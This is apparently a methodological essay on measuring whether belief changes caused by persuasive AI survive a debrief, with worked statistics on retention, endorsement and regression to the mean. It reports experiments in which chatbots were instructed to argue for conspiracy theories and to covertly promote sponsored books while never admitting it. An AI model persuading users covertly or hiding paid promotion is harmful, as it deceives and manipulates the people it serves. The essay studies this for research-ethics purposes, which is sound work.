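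The fourth experiment (1,272 people) used four newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. When told to argue for the theory, the first three raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14 points because it argued against the theory in most conversations.

This time, people whom an AI had argued out of a theory also had a corrective conversation. Costello and colleagues report that the corrections again reversed the rise in belief but left the fall in place, so the conversation doesn't simply return people to where they started. GPT-4o was correcting false claims about theories that were mostly false, so its corrections could remove bad arguments against a theory without making the theory any more plausible. A similar debrief is likely to favor whichever side the correcting AI would label correct.

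### Why belief ended below the baseline

Overcorrection, where a debrief pushes a belief past its starting point, most likely happened in these experiments because the corrective conversation was itself persuasive. In the first experiment, an AI that argued against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points in people no AI had argued into believing it. GPT-4o's rebuttals probably included some of the same arguments.

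Participants didn't rate the theory between the written disclosure and the rebuttals, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the 19.2-point drop. The disclosure could have removed about 7 points and the rebuttals another 12, or the disclosure could have removed the entire 13.6-point rise and the rebuttals fewer than 6 points more. An extra rating between the two steps would have helped, although people might then have stuck to the answer they had just given.

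Resentment could also have contributed, if participants wanted to distance themselves from anything the AI had said. So could a demand effect, since they had just had to affirm that they had probably seen false claims. And some of the rise might have faded without any debrief. The researchers left out a control group because earlier participants who chatted with an AI about something unrelated barely changed their beliefs. But those participants had no new belief to lose, so we can't use their results to estimate how quickly a new belief fades.

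Some people may also be easier for any AI to persuade. Those who said they trusted AI changed their minds more in both directions. If the first AI persuades mostly people who trust AI, a second AI can easily persuade them back, so a large reversal in this group may partly reflect how persuadable they are.

Ending below the baseline is a good outcome when the belief is a conspiracy theory. The researchers' fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false, so most participants left with a more accurate view than they arrived with. Questions about street closures or taxes often have no correct answer to move people towards. A participant who arrives at 40 and leaves at 30 in a study of these questions has an opinion that the researchers gave her, and she may not realize it.

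### Four debriefs instead of one

To find out which part of a debrief changes people's minds, researchers can randomly assign participants to one of four groups after the second belief rating. The first group learns the AI's purpose, instructions and tactics (reveal only). The second reads corrections and missing facts about the topic (rebut only). The third receives both, and the fourth reads an unrelated text of about the same length. Everyone then gives the third belief rating and answers the endorsement items. Before participants leave, the researchers show them any part of the debrief they haven't seen.

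An ordinary debrief often reveals a tactic and argues against the AI's case at the same time. For example, telling a participant that the AI left out a fall in visits by people over 75 reveals the omission and also gives her an argument against the closure. The reveal-only text could say that the AI left out a finding that counted against the closure, without saying what it was. The rebut-only text would give the finding as further information about street closures.

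The separation won't be perfect. People who read a correction may suspect that the AI was biased, and people who learn that it withheld something may guess what it was. The researchers can check for this by asking everyone, after the ratings, what they think the AI was trying to do. If most people in the rebut-only group say it was trying to persuade them, the correction partly acted as a reveal.

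The invented results below show average support for the closure. Support rose from 40 to 60 during the dialogue. In the first four rows, it falls to 41 after the full debrief, so researchers who gave everyone that debrief couldn't tell these four cases apart.

| Neither | Reveal only | Rebut only | Both | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 43 | 57 | 41 | Learning the AI's purpose undid most of the shift |
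| 59 | 57 | 43 | 41 | New arguments undid most of the shift, and the AI's purpose hardly mattered |
| 59 | 57 | 56 | 41 | People needed a reason to doubt the AI and something to put in place of its arguments |
| 45 | 44 | 43 | 41 | Most of the shift faded without any debrief |
| 59 | 58 | 57 | 57 | People accept the change, or the debrief failed |
| 59 | 50 | 33 | 31 | The rebuttal overcorrected |

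The effect of the reveal alone is the reveal-only average minus the neither average, and the effect of the rebuttal is calculated in the same way. The interaction shows whether the two parts do more together than their separate effects would suggest:

interaction = both − reveal only − rebut only + neither

In the third row the interaction is 41 − 57 − 56 + 59, or −13, so the combination lowered support by 13 points more than the sum of the two separate effects. In the first two rows it is 0. With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±4 points for each separate effect and ±5.5 points for the interaction. Those intervals are narrow enough to distinguish the first three rows, but not to explain the small differences in the fourth.

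The group that receives neither part is the easiest to leave out, but it also lets researchers measure how much ratings fall without a debrief. Researchers often analyze only movers, and some people will have counted as movers only because they happened to give an unusually high second rating. Their next rating will tend to be lower whatever they read in between. Without this group, researchers would attribute that drop to the debrief.

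A fifth group would read the rebuttal without having had the persuasive dialogue, to show how persuasive the rebuttal is by itself. If their support falls from 40 to 33, the rebuttal is lowering support even among people the AI hadn't tried to persuade, and the researchers should expect it to overcorrect. They could then shorten it or add the strongest honest arguments for the closure. Balance matters more here than in the conspiracy experiments because reasonable people disagree about street closures.

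The endorsement items need no rewording because they ask about the change and how the AI argued, without mentioning the debrief. People who get only the reveal judge the change without knowing exactly what the AI withheld. Their acceptance rate helps explain the result, but the main result should come from the group with the fullest information. If 70% accept the belief after the reveal alone and 45% after the reveal and rebuttal, the missing facts probably troubled people more than the AI's orders did. Acceptance of the method could easily show the opposite pattern, dropping sharply after the reveal and changing little after the rebuttal.

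### Checking that people understood and believed it

None of this works if people haven't taken in what they read. Questions with right and wrong answers are a better check than the compulsory confirmation in the conspiracy experiments:

> What did we tell the AI to do? (Argue for closing the street, argue against closing it, present both sides, don't remember)
>
> If the evidence had been against closing the street, what would the AI have done? (Argued against closing it, argued for closing it anyway, stayed neutral, don't remember)
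>
> The AI said that visits to a nearby town's main street rose by 20% after a closure. Is this true or false, as far as you know?
>
> How likely do you think it is that we have now told you the truth about the AI? (0 to 100)

The question about the 20% figure, which is correct in the earlier example, tests whether the debrief has made people doubt everything. Blank and Launay looked for a similar effect of warnings. Memory for details that nobody had misrepresented was 74.7% correct without a warning and 71.4% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A debrief about an AI that misled people could have a larger effect. If many participants now call the true figure false, some of those who dropped the belief may have done so out of general distrust.

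These questions should come after the belief rating and the endorsement items, because asking them first repeats the contents of the debrief and may suggest which points ought to change people's minds. Researchers can also record how long people spend on each page. Greenspan and Loftus split their debriefs into short pages and kept participants on each one for several seconds, which makes skipping harder but doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the text.

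Dropping everyone who fails the check can undo the random assignment. Suppose 90% of the reveal-only group pass, but only 65% of the group with both parts do, because its text is twice as long. The people who remain in the second group are probably more patient and better readers, so the groups are no longer comparable. It is safer to report the results for everyone first, and then report the results for those who passed as a description of what informed participants said.

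Researchers need to check for suspicion twice. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* advises them to probe gently for participants' suspicions before gradually explaining the deception. An open question such as "What do you think this study was about?" works well between the second belief rating and the debrief. A participant who had already guessed that the AI was trying to persuade her has less to learn from the debrief, so an unchanged opinion doesn't mean the debrief failed.

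Asking participants whether they think the researchers have now told the truth helps detect suspicion of the debrief. This question should come last because it may itself raise doubts. If someone keeps the new belief but gives the debrief a 20% chance of being true, researchers can't count that as endorsement. Showing participants the AI's actual instructions next to their own transcript may reduce such doubts.

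People can also appear to accept a debrief without believing it. In Greenspan and Loftus's model, people who are told that one of their memories is false may defend the memory, reject the feedback, go along with it without believing it, or give the memory up. According to the model, a credible and persuasive debrief from someone in authority makes people more likely to respond in one of the last two ways. So if everyone who reads a debrief reports less belief afterwards, some of them may only be going along with it.

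To help sort these cases, researchers can ask after the ratings, "What is the main reason for the rating you just gave?" and have two people code the answers without knowing which debrief each participant read. Someone who still supports the closure because of a figure the debrief called false has either missed that part or kept relying on the figure. If she passed the comprehension questions, she more likely kept relying on it, which is fairly direct evidence of perseverance. If she instead mentions the café tables and also gives arguments against the closure, considered acceptance is a better guess, though still uncertain because people can invent a sensible reason after the fact.

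Asking again about a week later gives a further check. People who only went along with the debrief may drift back towards the new belief once the researchers' explanation is less fresh, while people who really gave up that belief should stay near their third rating. In the conspiracy experiments, the third rating came straight after the corrective conversation, so it can't show how long the reversal lasted. The group that received neither part can't serve as a comparison after a week, because its members will have had the full debrief by then. Delaying their debrief to keep the comparison would leave them misled for that long, which would be hard to justify.

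## Testing the ratings against choices that cost something

On a rating scale, participants can be polite to the researchers, or defend a belief change to avoid looking gullible, without losing anything. Researchers can test the ratings by having participants make a choice with real money at stake before the debrief and repeat it afterwards. Someone who gives up money to stand by the change probably means it, or at least cares more about appearances than about the money.

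### The book-choice experiments

The most detailed example so far is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (April 2026), by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to pick one to receive after the study, from a catalog of 5,495 well-reviewed titles. They randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

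One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top of the results. The other four groups talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five models, chosen at random: Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. In the placement condition, the chatbot listed a sponsored book first but didn't promote it. In the persuasion condition, it was instructed to promote sponsored books and never admit doing so. In the covert condition, it also had to avoid raising suspicion. In the labeled condition, the chatbot still promoted sponsored books, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books.

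In the persuasion condition, 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search page. In the placement condition, 26.8% did, which wasn't significantly more than with search, so the increase came from the instruction to persuade rather than the chat format. The five models didn't differ significantly within any condition.

With the "Sponsored" label, 55.5% of participants still picked a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may also help more than 5.7 points suggests. This matters in practice because OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

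After picking a book, participants chose between keeping it and taking a dollar. In a pilot with two dollars, almost everyone had taken the cash. The researchers then debriefed participants about the experiment's purpose, told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The second choice determined what they received. (The researchers later found that they couldn't supply eBooks and paid out the retail price instead, but nobody knew this at the time.)

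### What changed after the debrief

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the debrief wouldn't change these choices. It did in all four chatbot conditions:

| Condition | Picked a sponsored book | Kept their book before the debrief | Kept it after | Change (points) | Change minus that for search | As a share of those who first kept their book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 | | |
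| Placement | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 | −2.0 | 6.5% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 | −4.0 | 10.5% |
| Persuasion, labeled | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 | −3.8 | 9.7% |
| Persuasion, covert | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 | −4.0 | 10.4% |

The last two columns are calculations from the published counts. The share of people keeping their book fell by 5.2 points in the persuasion condition. It also fell by 1.2 points in the search condition, where no chatbot had persuaded anyone, perhaps because some people change their answer whenever they are asked twice. The difference is 4.0 points. Only the 37.6% of participants who had first kept their book could later give it up, so the extra fall amounts to about 10.5% of them (4.0 divided by 37.6).

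That estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.0-point difference is about 0.7 to 7.2 points, which is equivalent to 2% to 19% of those who first kept their book. The 2.0-point difference between placement and search could easily be due to chance.

These are also net changes. In the persuasion condition, 26 people gave up their book after the debrief, and 5 who had taken the dollar now wanted the book. In the search condition, the numbers were 10 and 5. Of the people who first kept a book, 17% of the 152 in the persuasion condition later gave it up, compared with 8% of the 133 in the search condition.

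### Conviction or a crude measure

Salvi and colleagues think the chatbots produced genuine conviction. They argue that if people had picked sponsored books without really wanting them, they would readily have taken the dollar, yet people in the persuasion conditions kept their books at least as often as people who used search. Of the 152 people who first kept their book in the persuasion condition, 126 kept it again after learning what the chatbot had been doing. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which simulates shopping agents, describes the evidence more cautiously, as showing no significant decline between conditions in this one outcome.

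In the persuasion condition, 62% of participants took the dollar before the debrief, so they could not show regret afterwards. The rest were presumably those who liked their book best. Most of them stood by their choice, but only about a third of everyone in that condition ended up with their book.

A single price also can't detect smaller changes of mind. Suppose a participant would want at least $1.60 to give up her book before the debrief and at least $1.20 after it. Her minimum has dropped by a quarter, but she would turn down a $1 offer both times. That dollar was half of the $2 participants earned for taking part, so it was enough to tempt many of them, but it couldn't measure how strongly the others felt.

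Participants also could not exchange their book for a different one. Someone who felt cheated out of a better novel could only keep the sponsored book or take a dollar, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. Keeping the book could therefore be sensible even for someone who strongly regretted listening to the chatbot.

Some people may also have kept their answer because they wanted to look consistent. Staying consistent costs more when a dollar is at stake than it does on a rating scale, but some people will give up a dollar to avoid admitting that a chatbot fooled them. The sample may also have been unusually forgiving, because the researchers recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception.

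### People who kept unsponsored books

The people who kept their book include many whom the chatbot hadn't steered. In the persuasion condition, 157 of the 404 participants picked an unsponsored book, and the published results don't separate their keep-or-cash choices from everyone else's. If people with sponsored and unsponsored books were equally likely to keep them at first, about 93 of the 152 who did so had a sponsored one. If all 26 who later gave up their book were in that group, 28% of the group changed their minds, compared with 17% of all 152.

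This also complicates the comparison with search, where only 90 people had picked a sponsored book, compared with 247 in the persuasion condition. After the debrief, 11 people gave up a book for every 100 who had picked a sponsored one in search, 13 in placement, 11 in persuasion, 10 in labeled persuasion and 15 in covert persuasion. These rates are similar. If most of the people who gave up a book had a sponsored one, the debrief may have had a larger effect in the persuasion conditions mainly because more people there had a sponsored book to give up. They may have been no more bothered by being talked into a book than by finding it at the top of a search page.

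That is speculative until we know which books people gave up. Salvi and colleagues plan to release their data on publication. Splitting the second choice by sponsored and unsponsored books would then be a simple check.

Some people who picked a sponsored book would have done so without persuasion. In the persuasion condition, 61.2% picked one, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot only listed a sponsored book first, so the instruction to persuade accounts for a little over half of the 61.2%. Nobody can tell which people would have picked the same book anyway. A researcher could identify the people whose choice changed by asking everyone to choose from a neutral list before the conversation and again after it, though making an initial choice might make them harder to persuade.

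### A more sensitive second choice

The simplest improvement is to let participants swap books after the debrief. They would see the original catalog descriptions of all the books the chatbot had recommended and could keep theirs, take another or take the cash. People who swap still want a book but reject the one the AI chose for them. Swaps are easier to offer when there are fewer options. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), participants talked with a shopping assistant for ten minutes and then chose between two novels by Haruki Murakami, so researchers using that design would only need to offer the other novel.

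Researchers can also replace the single dollar with a range of prices. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022), a study of slow computers, recorded the lowest payment each person would accept, capped at $16,384 for anyone who never accepted. In a book study, participants could state the lowest price at which they would sell their book back, before and after the debrief. The researchers would then draw an offer at random and buy the book for that amount if it was at least as high as the stated price. Participants can't gain by exaggerating, because the price they state decides only whether they sell, not how much they get. This would detect the fall from $1.60 to $1.20 that a single one-dollar offer would miss.

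Testing ratings against choices requires the same people to provide both, which participants in the book experiments didn't do. Suppose 100 people keep a sponsored book before the debrief. Afterwards, 70 say they accept the change in their preference, and 30 say they reject it. If 4 of the 70 and 15 of the 30 then swap or sell their book, the ratings predict behavior fairly well. If about a fifth of each group does, people may have given their ratings mostly out of politeness, or the choice may depend mostly on how much they need the money. Researchers should randomize whether the rating or the choice comes first, since people may adjust the second to match the first.

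### Withdrawing data

Most deception studies already give participants another choice after the debrief, which is whether to ask the researchers to delete their data. Northern Illinois University says in its guidelines that this offer compensates for the lack of informed consent beforehand. The withdrawal rate may not be a reliable sign of how many people object to what the AI did.

Researchers don't often report withdrawal rates, and the rates they do report tend to be extremely low. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) debriefed participants about language models that were instructed to be Republican-leaning, Democratic-leaning or neutral. The form included a "Delete Data" button and stated that participants would still be paid if they used it, but nobody did. Nobody withdrew from the false-memory experiment in *Unringing the bell* either.

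Inertia could explain much of this. The University of Antwerp suggests ending an online survey with a link for people who object to the use of their data, so anyone who does nothing stays in. In the debrief for *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), participants learned that supposedly personal predictions were random and were told to click "Next" unless they wanted to withdraw. To withdraw, they had to tick a box acknowledging that they might lose their bonus. If 10% of participants objected to the use of their data but only one in five of them acted, the withdrawal rate would be 2%. With money at stake, an even lower rate would be unsurprising.

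More time to decide doesn't necessarily help. Daemen University's *Debriefing Checklist* gives participants at least 48 hours, which lets them think it over but also gives them time to forget. To reduce inertia, researchers could show equally prominent "Keep my data" and "Delete my data" buttons, with neither preselected, and promise the same payment for either choice.

Even then, participants are deciding about their data, not the belief. They may leave their data in because they think research on manipulative AI matters, or take it out because they value their privacy. In *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which studied how people make decisions across psychological tasks, 10 participants kept their data out of the public release. A deception study therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same offer after an honest conversation. If 3% of each group withdraws, the deception probably isn't the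 reason.

Withdrawal can also distort the ratings that remain. If 60 of 100 movers accept the change and 10 of the other 40 delete their data, acceptance appears to be 60 out of 90, or 67%. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* secretly slowed down people's devices and let them withdraw silently, in which case the researchers received none of their data. That protects participants well but prevents any comparison between those who left and those who stayed. With approval from an ethics committee, researchers could keep an anonymous count of withdrawals in each condition and report acceptance as a range. In the example above, the range is 60% to 70%, depending on whether none or all of the 10 people who withdrew had accepted the change.

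Online participants who close their browser before a study ends receive neither the debrief nor the offer to withdraw, as *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out. Leaving may be a sign of objection, but it seems to be rare. In the UK campaign experiment, 1,025 people reached a disclosure card before the conversation. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 5 of them quit with the card on screen, and 10 more quit before the chat began. Of these 15, 10 had seen the longer card about the chatbot's aim, and 5 had seen only the AI label. These numbers are too small to show that the longer card drove people away.

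### Donations and the other side's case

Researchers can test opinions about a street closure by asking participants to divide a $2 bonus between themselves and a group that campaigns for the closure, then letting them revise the split after the debrief. Suppose people who talked with the AI give an average of $1.20 at first and $1.00 after the debrief, while a control group gives $0.80 both times. The AI raised donations by 40 cents, and 20 cents of that increase remains after the debrief, so retention is 50%.

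Taking money back from a good cause can feel mean, which may keep donations high even among people who no longer agree with the campaign. So participants should also be able to redirect the money, for example to a group that opposes the closure or to an unrelated charity. The researchers must not send any money until everyone has made the second choice, or some of it will go to a campaign the donor no longer supports.

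Researchers can also ask participants whether they want to spend three minutes reading the best case against the closure or would rather finish. Reading takes time, so a request is a sign of real interest, but it doesn't show whether they accept the change. One participant may ask because she has begun to doubt the AI's arguments, and another because she is confident and wants to test her view. People who decline may be satisfied with what they know or simply in a hurry. The request is more useful if participants also rate their belief before and after the reading. If someone asks for the opposing case, reads it and still supports the closure, her acceptance should count for more than that of someone who has heard only the AI's side.

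## Calculating and reporting the results

In the same experiment, two-thirds of people can accept the belief an AI persuaded them of while fewer than half accept the method it used. Either figure alone will mislead readers, so researchers need to state exactly what they calculated and which participants they included.

In an invented study of 1,200 people, researchers randomly assign 600 to talk with an AI that argues for closing a town's main street to cars, and the other 600, the control group, to talk with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone rates the closure from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first group then reads the debrief, the control group reads an unrelated text, and everyone gives a third rating.

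| Mean support for the closure | Baseline (0) | After the conversation (1) | After the debrief or other text (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive AI (T) | 50 | 62 | 57 |
| Control (C) | 50 | 50.5 | 51 |

### The formulas

Using the letters and numbers in the table:

net shift = (T1 − T0) − (C1 − C0) = 12 − 0.5 = 11.5 points

remaining shift = (T2 − T0) − (C2 − C0) = 7 − 1 = 6 points

retention = remaining shift ÷ net shift = 6 ÷ 11.5 = 52%

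If changes between any two ratings have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for retention is roughly 39% to 65%, so a summary should be no more precise than "about half."

Both groups start at exactly 50 here, which rarely happens. If the first group had started at 47 by chance, some of its later rise would just be a return towards the average, and subtracting the baseline would count that as persuasion. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score" illustrates this problem with an acupuncture trial. It recommends analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which compares the groups' later scores while adjusting for where each person started. Researchers can run it once for the second rating and once for the third, then divide the third-rating result by the second-rating result to get retention.

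The endorsement figures cover only movers, whom the researchers defined in advance as people whose support rose by at least 15 points. Of these movers, 240 answered both items. Only "completely accept" and "mostly accept" count as endorsement, so "unsure" does not.

| Number of movers | Endorse the method | Don't endorse the method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the belief | 90 | 70 | 160 |
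| Don't endorse the belief | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 240 |

share endorsing the belief = (both + belief only) ÷ movers = (90 + 70) ÷ 240 = 67%

share endorsing the method = (both + method only) ÷ movers = (90 + 10) ÷ 240 = 42%

share endorsing both = both ÷ movers = 90 ÷ 240 = 38%

The 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 72% for the belief and 36% to 48% for the method. Researchers should publish all four inner cells, because the totals alone don't show how the answers overlap. With 67% endorsing the belief and 42% the method, the share endorsing both could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The cells also show that 70 people agree with the AI about the street but don't accept how it argued.

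### When retention misleads

Retention is undefined when the net shift is zero, and it means little when the shift is small. If the AI had moved people by 1 point and half a point remained, the formula would give 50%. But each shift is uncertain by about 1.7 points either way, so there may have been no shift to retain. In that case, the researchers should report both shifts in points and leave out the percentage.

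Researchers shouldn't calculate retention for each person and then average the results. Someone who goes from 50 to 51 and then down to 41 has a retention of −900%, which could outweigh the results of dozens of other people.

Overcorrection makes retention negative. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, retention comes to about −43%, but saying that belief ended 5.8 points below the baseline is clearer. Averaging can also mask overcorrection. If half of the participants keep the whole shift and the other half end up equally far below their baseline, average retention is 0%, and it looks as if the debrief restored everyone's original opinion.

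An average can hide changes in opposite directions. The fall from 62 to 57 could mean that all 600 people dropped by 5 points, or that 100 dropped by 36 points, 60 rose by 10 and the rest stayed where they were. Retention is 52% either way. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, for example, the overall 4-point fall was the net result of 97 people switching from the book to cash and 17 switching the other way.

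A graph of the whole distribution can show differences that averages miss. Costello and colleagues plotted the share of participants whose belief moved by at least 1 point, at least 2 points and so on. In their first experiment, the average effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy theory were similar, but 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The same kind of graph could show how far people moved back after a debrief.

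### Choosing movers by a noisy score

Some people count as movers only because their baseline happened to be low or their second rating high. In the invented study, 60 people in the control group also rose by at least 15 points, although they received neither an argument for the closure nor a debrief. They were 21 points above their baseline at the second rating but only 11 points above it at the third. Anyone who mistook them for persuaded people would conclude that a debrief had undone about half of the persuasion.

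This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores on one measurement to have less extreme scores on another. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) shows how it misleads psychologists who study unconscious perception by selecting participants who seem to have noticed nothing. Shanks simulated 200 people with scores on two measures that correlated at 0.28. The quarter with the lowest scores on one measure averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on that measure, but only 0.34 below the mean on the other. When both measures are expressed in standard deviations from their means, the expected score on one is the score on the other multiplied by the correlation between them.

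The 240 movers rose by 30 points on average, 18 more than their whole group's 12-point rise. Suppose that, without a debrief, people's changes from baseline at the second and third ratings would have correlated at 0.75 and had the same spread. The movers would then be expected to be 12 + 0.75 × 18, or 25.5, points above baseline at the third rating. They are actually 16 points above it. About 4.5 of the 14 points they lost would therefore have been expected without the debrief, and attributing all 14 to the debrief overstates its effect by nearly half. Researchers can estimate the correlation from a group that gives its third rating before receiving the debrief.

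If the baseline rating is low by chance, both later ratings look like gains, which can be mistaken for persuasion that persisted after the debrief.

This problem also affects the endorsement figures. Since 60 people in the control group crossed the margin, up to about 60 of the 240 movers would probably have crossed it without the persuasive AI, so they have no AI-caused change to endorse. Endorsement among the other 180 is 56% if all 60 said they accept the change, and 89% if none of them did.

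The simplest protection is to calculate retention from everyone in both groups, as in the 52% figure, and to use movers only for the endorsement items. Researchers can also measure the baseline more than once, which *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests for trials of pain treatments. They could then use one baseline to select the movers and another to measure how far they moved.

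It also helps to report the results for several margins. *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption* (McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff, 2014) similarly used four cutoffs to examine changes in the scores of 967 people in New Zealand who answered a drinking questionnaire twice, six months apart. People with higher first scores tended to show larger falls or smaller rises. In the invented study, endorsement of the belief might be 70% with a margin of 10 points, 67% with 15 and 62% with 20, perhaps because a small change is easier to accept.

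### People who quit before the debrief

Another 30 movers closed their browser after the second rating and never saw the debrief. Leaving them out treats them as if they would have answered like everyone else. Researchers can instead report the same kind of range as for people who withdraw their data, from none of the missing people endorsing the belief to all of them:

lowest share = endorsers ÷ (movers who answered + missing movers) = 160 ÷ 270 = 59%

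highest share = (endorsers + missing movers) ÷ (movers who answered + missing movers) = 190 ÷ 270 = 70%

For the method, the range is 37% to 48%. These ranges don't include sampling uncertainty. Adding a 95% confidence interval at each end widens them to about 53% to 76% for the belief and 31% to 54% for the method. The researchers can still say that most movers endorse the belief, but can no longer be confident that most don't endorse the method.

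The same 30 people are missing from the third mean. They would make up about 5% of the group if they were included, bringing it to 630 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, their missing answers leave the group's mean uncertain by almost 5 points in the worst case.

Extreme assumptions like these are usually too pessimistic, but a paper should still give the range because readers can't work it out without the number of missing movers. It should also say when people left and from which group. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* does this well. Among participants who reached the page where they first saw their policy issue, 6.3% of the group without a disclosure didn't finish, compared with 8.2% and 8.1% of the groups that saw a disclosure card. Only 12 people quit after submitting the questions that followed the chat. Similar dropout rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people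 could still have left each group.

### A fall that isn't significant

In a smaller version of the study, with 40 people in each group and the same means, the net fall after the debrief would still be 5.5 points (11.5 − 6), but it would no longer be statistically significant (p is about 0.10). The 95% confidence interval would run from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 12, so the debrief could have reversed the entire shift. The researchers therefore couldn't conclude that the debrief had no effect or that people stand by their new opinion.

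Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a nonsignificant result. He recommends an equivalence test, like the one in the campaign experiment. It combines two one-sided tests, one against each of the limits set in advance. Both are significant at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits.

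Suppose the researchers set the limits at 3 points in either direction. In the study with 600 people per group, the 90% interval for the fall is about 4.1 to 6.9 points, so the fall is real and large enough to matter. In the study with 40 per group, the interval is about 0 to 11 points, so the fall could be negligible or well above the limit. A very large study could also find a fall that is statistically significant but too small to matter.

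Equivalence tests need many participants. According to Lakens, a test needs 429 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out differences of 0.2 standard deviations (3 points here) or more when there is truly no difference. Halving the limit to 0.1 standard deviations raises that to 1,713 per group.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* makes this error when its discussion describes the drop in people keeping their book as absent in the search condition. The measured drop was 1.2 points, with a confidence interval from a drop of 3.1 to a rise of 0.6. That interval includes a drop almost as large as the 3.2 points in the placement condition, which the researchers counted as a real effect.

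A Bayes factor is another way to assess a null result. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and the Bayes factor was 6.5. This means the data were about 6.5 times as likely if the warning had no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified.

Claims that people accept belief changes from two AIs at equal rates need the same care. If 67% of 240 people whose beliefs changed after talking with one AI endorse their new belief, and 62% of 240 do for another AI, the 90% interval for the difference is about −2 to 12 points, so researchers who had decided that a 10-point difference would matter couldn't call the two rates equivalent.

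Even a successful equivalence test on the belief ratings wouldn't prove endorsement, since belief perseverance could produce the same result.

### What to fix before the data come in

Because so many figures are possible, researchers who choose one after seeing the results can pick whichever suits them. They should record at least four decisions in advance.

The margin for movers should be larger than the noise in the ratings. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* makes this point about diet studies, where a change no larger than normal measurement variation isn't evidence that a person responded. In the campaign experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, which combined three items into an opinion score, the published reliability figures imply a typical error of about 11 points in a person's change from one rating to the next. If errors of that size are normally distributed,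 a margin of 10 points would count about 19% of people whose opinion hadn't changed as movers, a margin of 15 points about 9%, and a margin of 20 points about 4%. These estimates may be too high, because someone who reads an item in an odd way will probably read it the same way ten minutes later, so the error cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other.

Researchers could instead count people who cross the midpoint of the scale. In *Just the Facts*, 16.5% of people who initially leaned towards a conspiracy theory leaned against it after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% when the AI had to persuade without evidence. This measure is easy to understand, but it counts someone who goes from 51 to 49 and misses someone who goes from 95 to 55.

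Researchers should choose in advance which item is primary, because that item determines the headline result. Otherwise, researchers in the invented study could report 67% if they want the AI to look acceptable and 42% if they don't. They should also specify which answers count as endorsement, since including "accept some and reject some" could raise the figure considerably.

The debrief text, including the rules for any part that varies with the transcript, needs to be final before the study starts. If the researchers soften the text halfway through, they should report the results for each version separately.

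Researchers should apply exclusion rules before random assignment where possible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr removed 109 people for incoherent answers or failed attention checks before assigning anyone to a group, so these exclusions couldn't make the groups differ. Researchers can't do this with a test of whether people understood the debrief, so the main result should include those who fail it.

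Planned analyses sometimes have to change. In the book experiments, Salvi and colleagues replaced the test they had planned for the choices people made after the debrief. They disclosed the switch and published the results of both tests, so readers can check that it didn't affect the conclusion.

### Is a majority enough?

The 50% mark has no special meaning here, although "a majority endorsed the change" can sound like a verdict. Voters use majorities to settle a single outcome that they all have to live with. The participants had separate conversations, so the 160 who accept their new belief can't accept it on behalf of the other 80.

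The rule also gives conflicting results depending on which percentage is used. In the invented study, the belief passes at 67%, but the method fails at 42% and the combination fails at 38%. The 160 people who endorse their new belief are only 27% of the 600 who talked with the persuasive AI.

A threshold is easier to defend when it is tied to a particular decision and a comparison. For example, researchers could decide beforehand to treat flattery as a problem if it lowers acceptance of the method by more than 10 points compared with the same AI arguing plainly. If someone insists on a fixed percentage, the lower end of the range, after allowing for missing people, should be above it. The belief figure in the invented example would then pass a threshold of 50% but not one of 60%.

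Some people may feel wronged however high the acceptance rate is, and the endorsement items don't identify them. The 140 movers who don't endorse the method might include 85 who reject it, 35 who accept some of it and 20 who are unsure. Even those who reject it may think it was clumsy without feeling wronged by it. The researchers should ask all 600 people a separate question, such as "Do you feel that you were wronged in this study?", because they also deceived the people who didn't move.

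Researchers should report how many people chose each point on the scale, because an average is a poor summary of the answers. In the campaign experiment, participants rated the statement "I feel deceived by my conversation partner" before the debrief, and the mean was 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. That mean and the published spread are compatible with 75 of the 1,500 people choosing 6 or 7.
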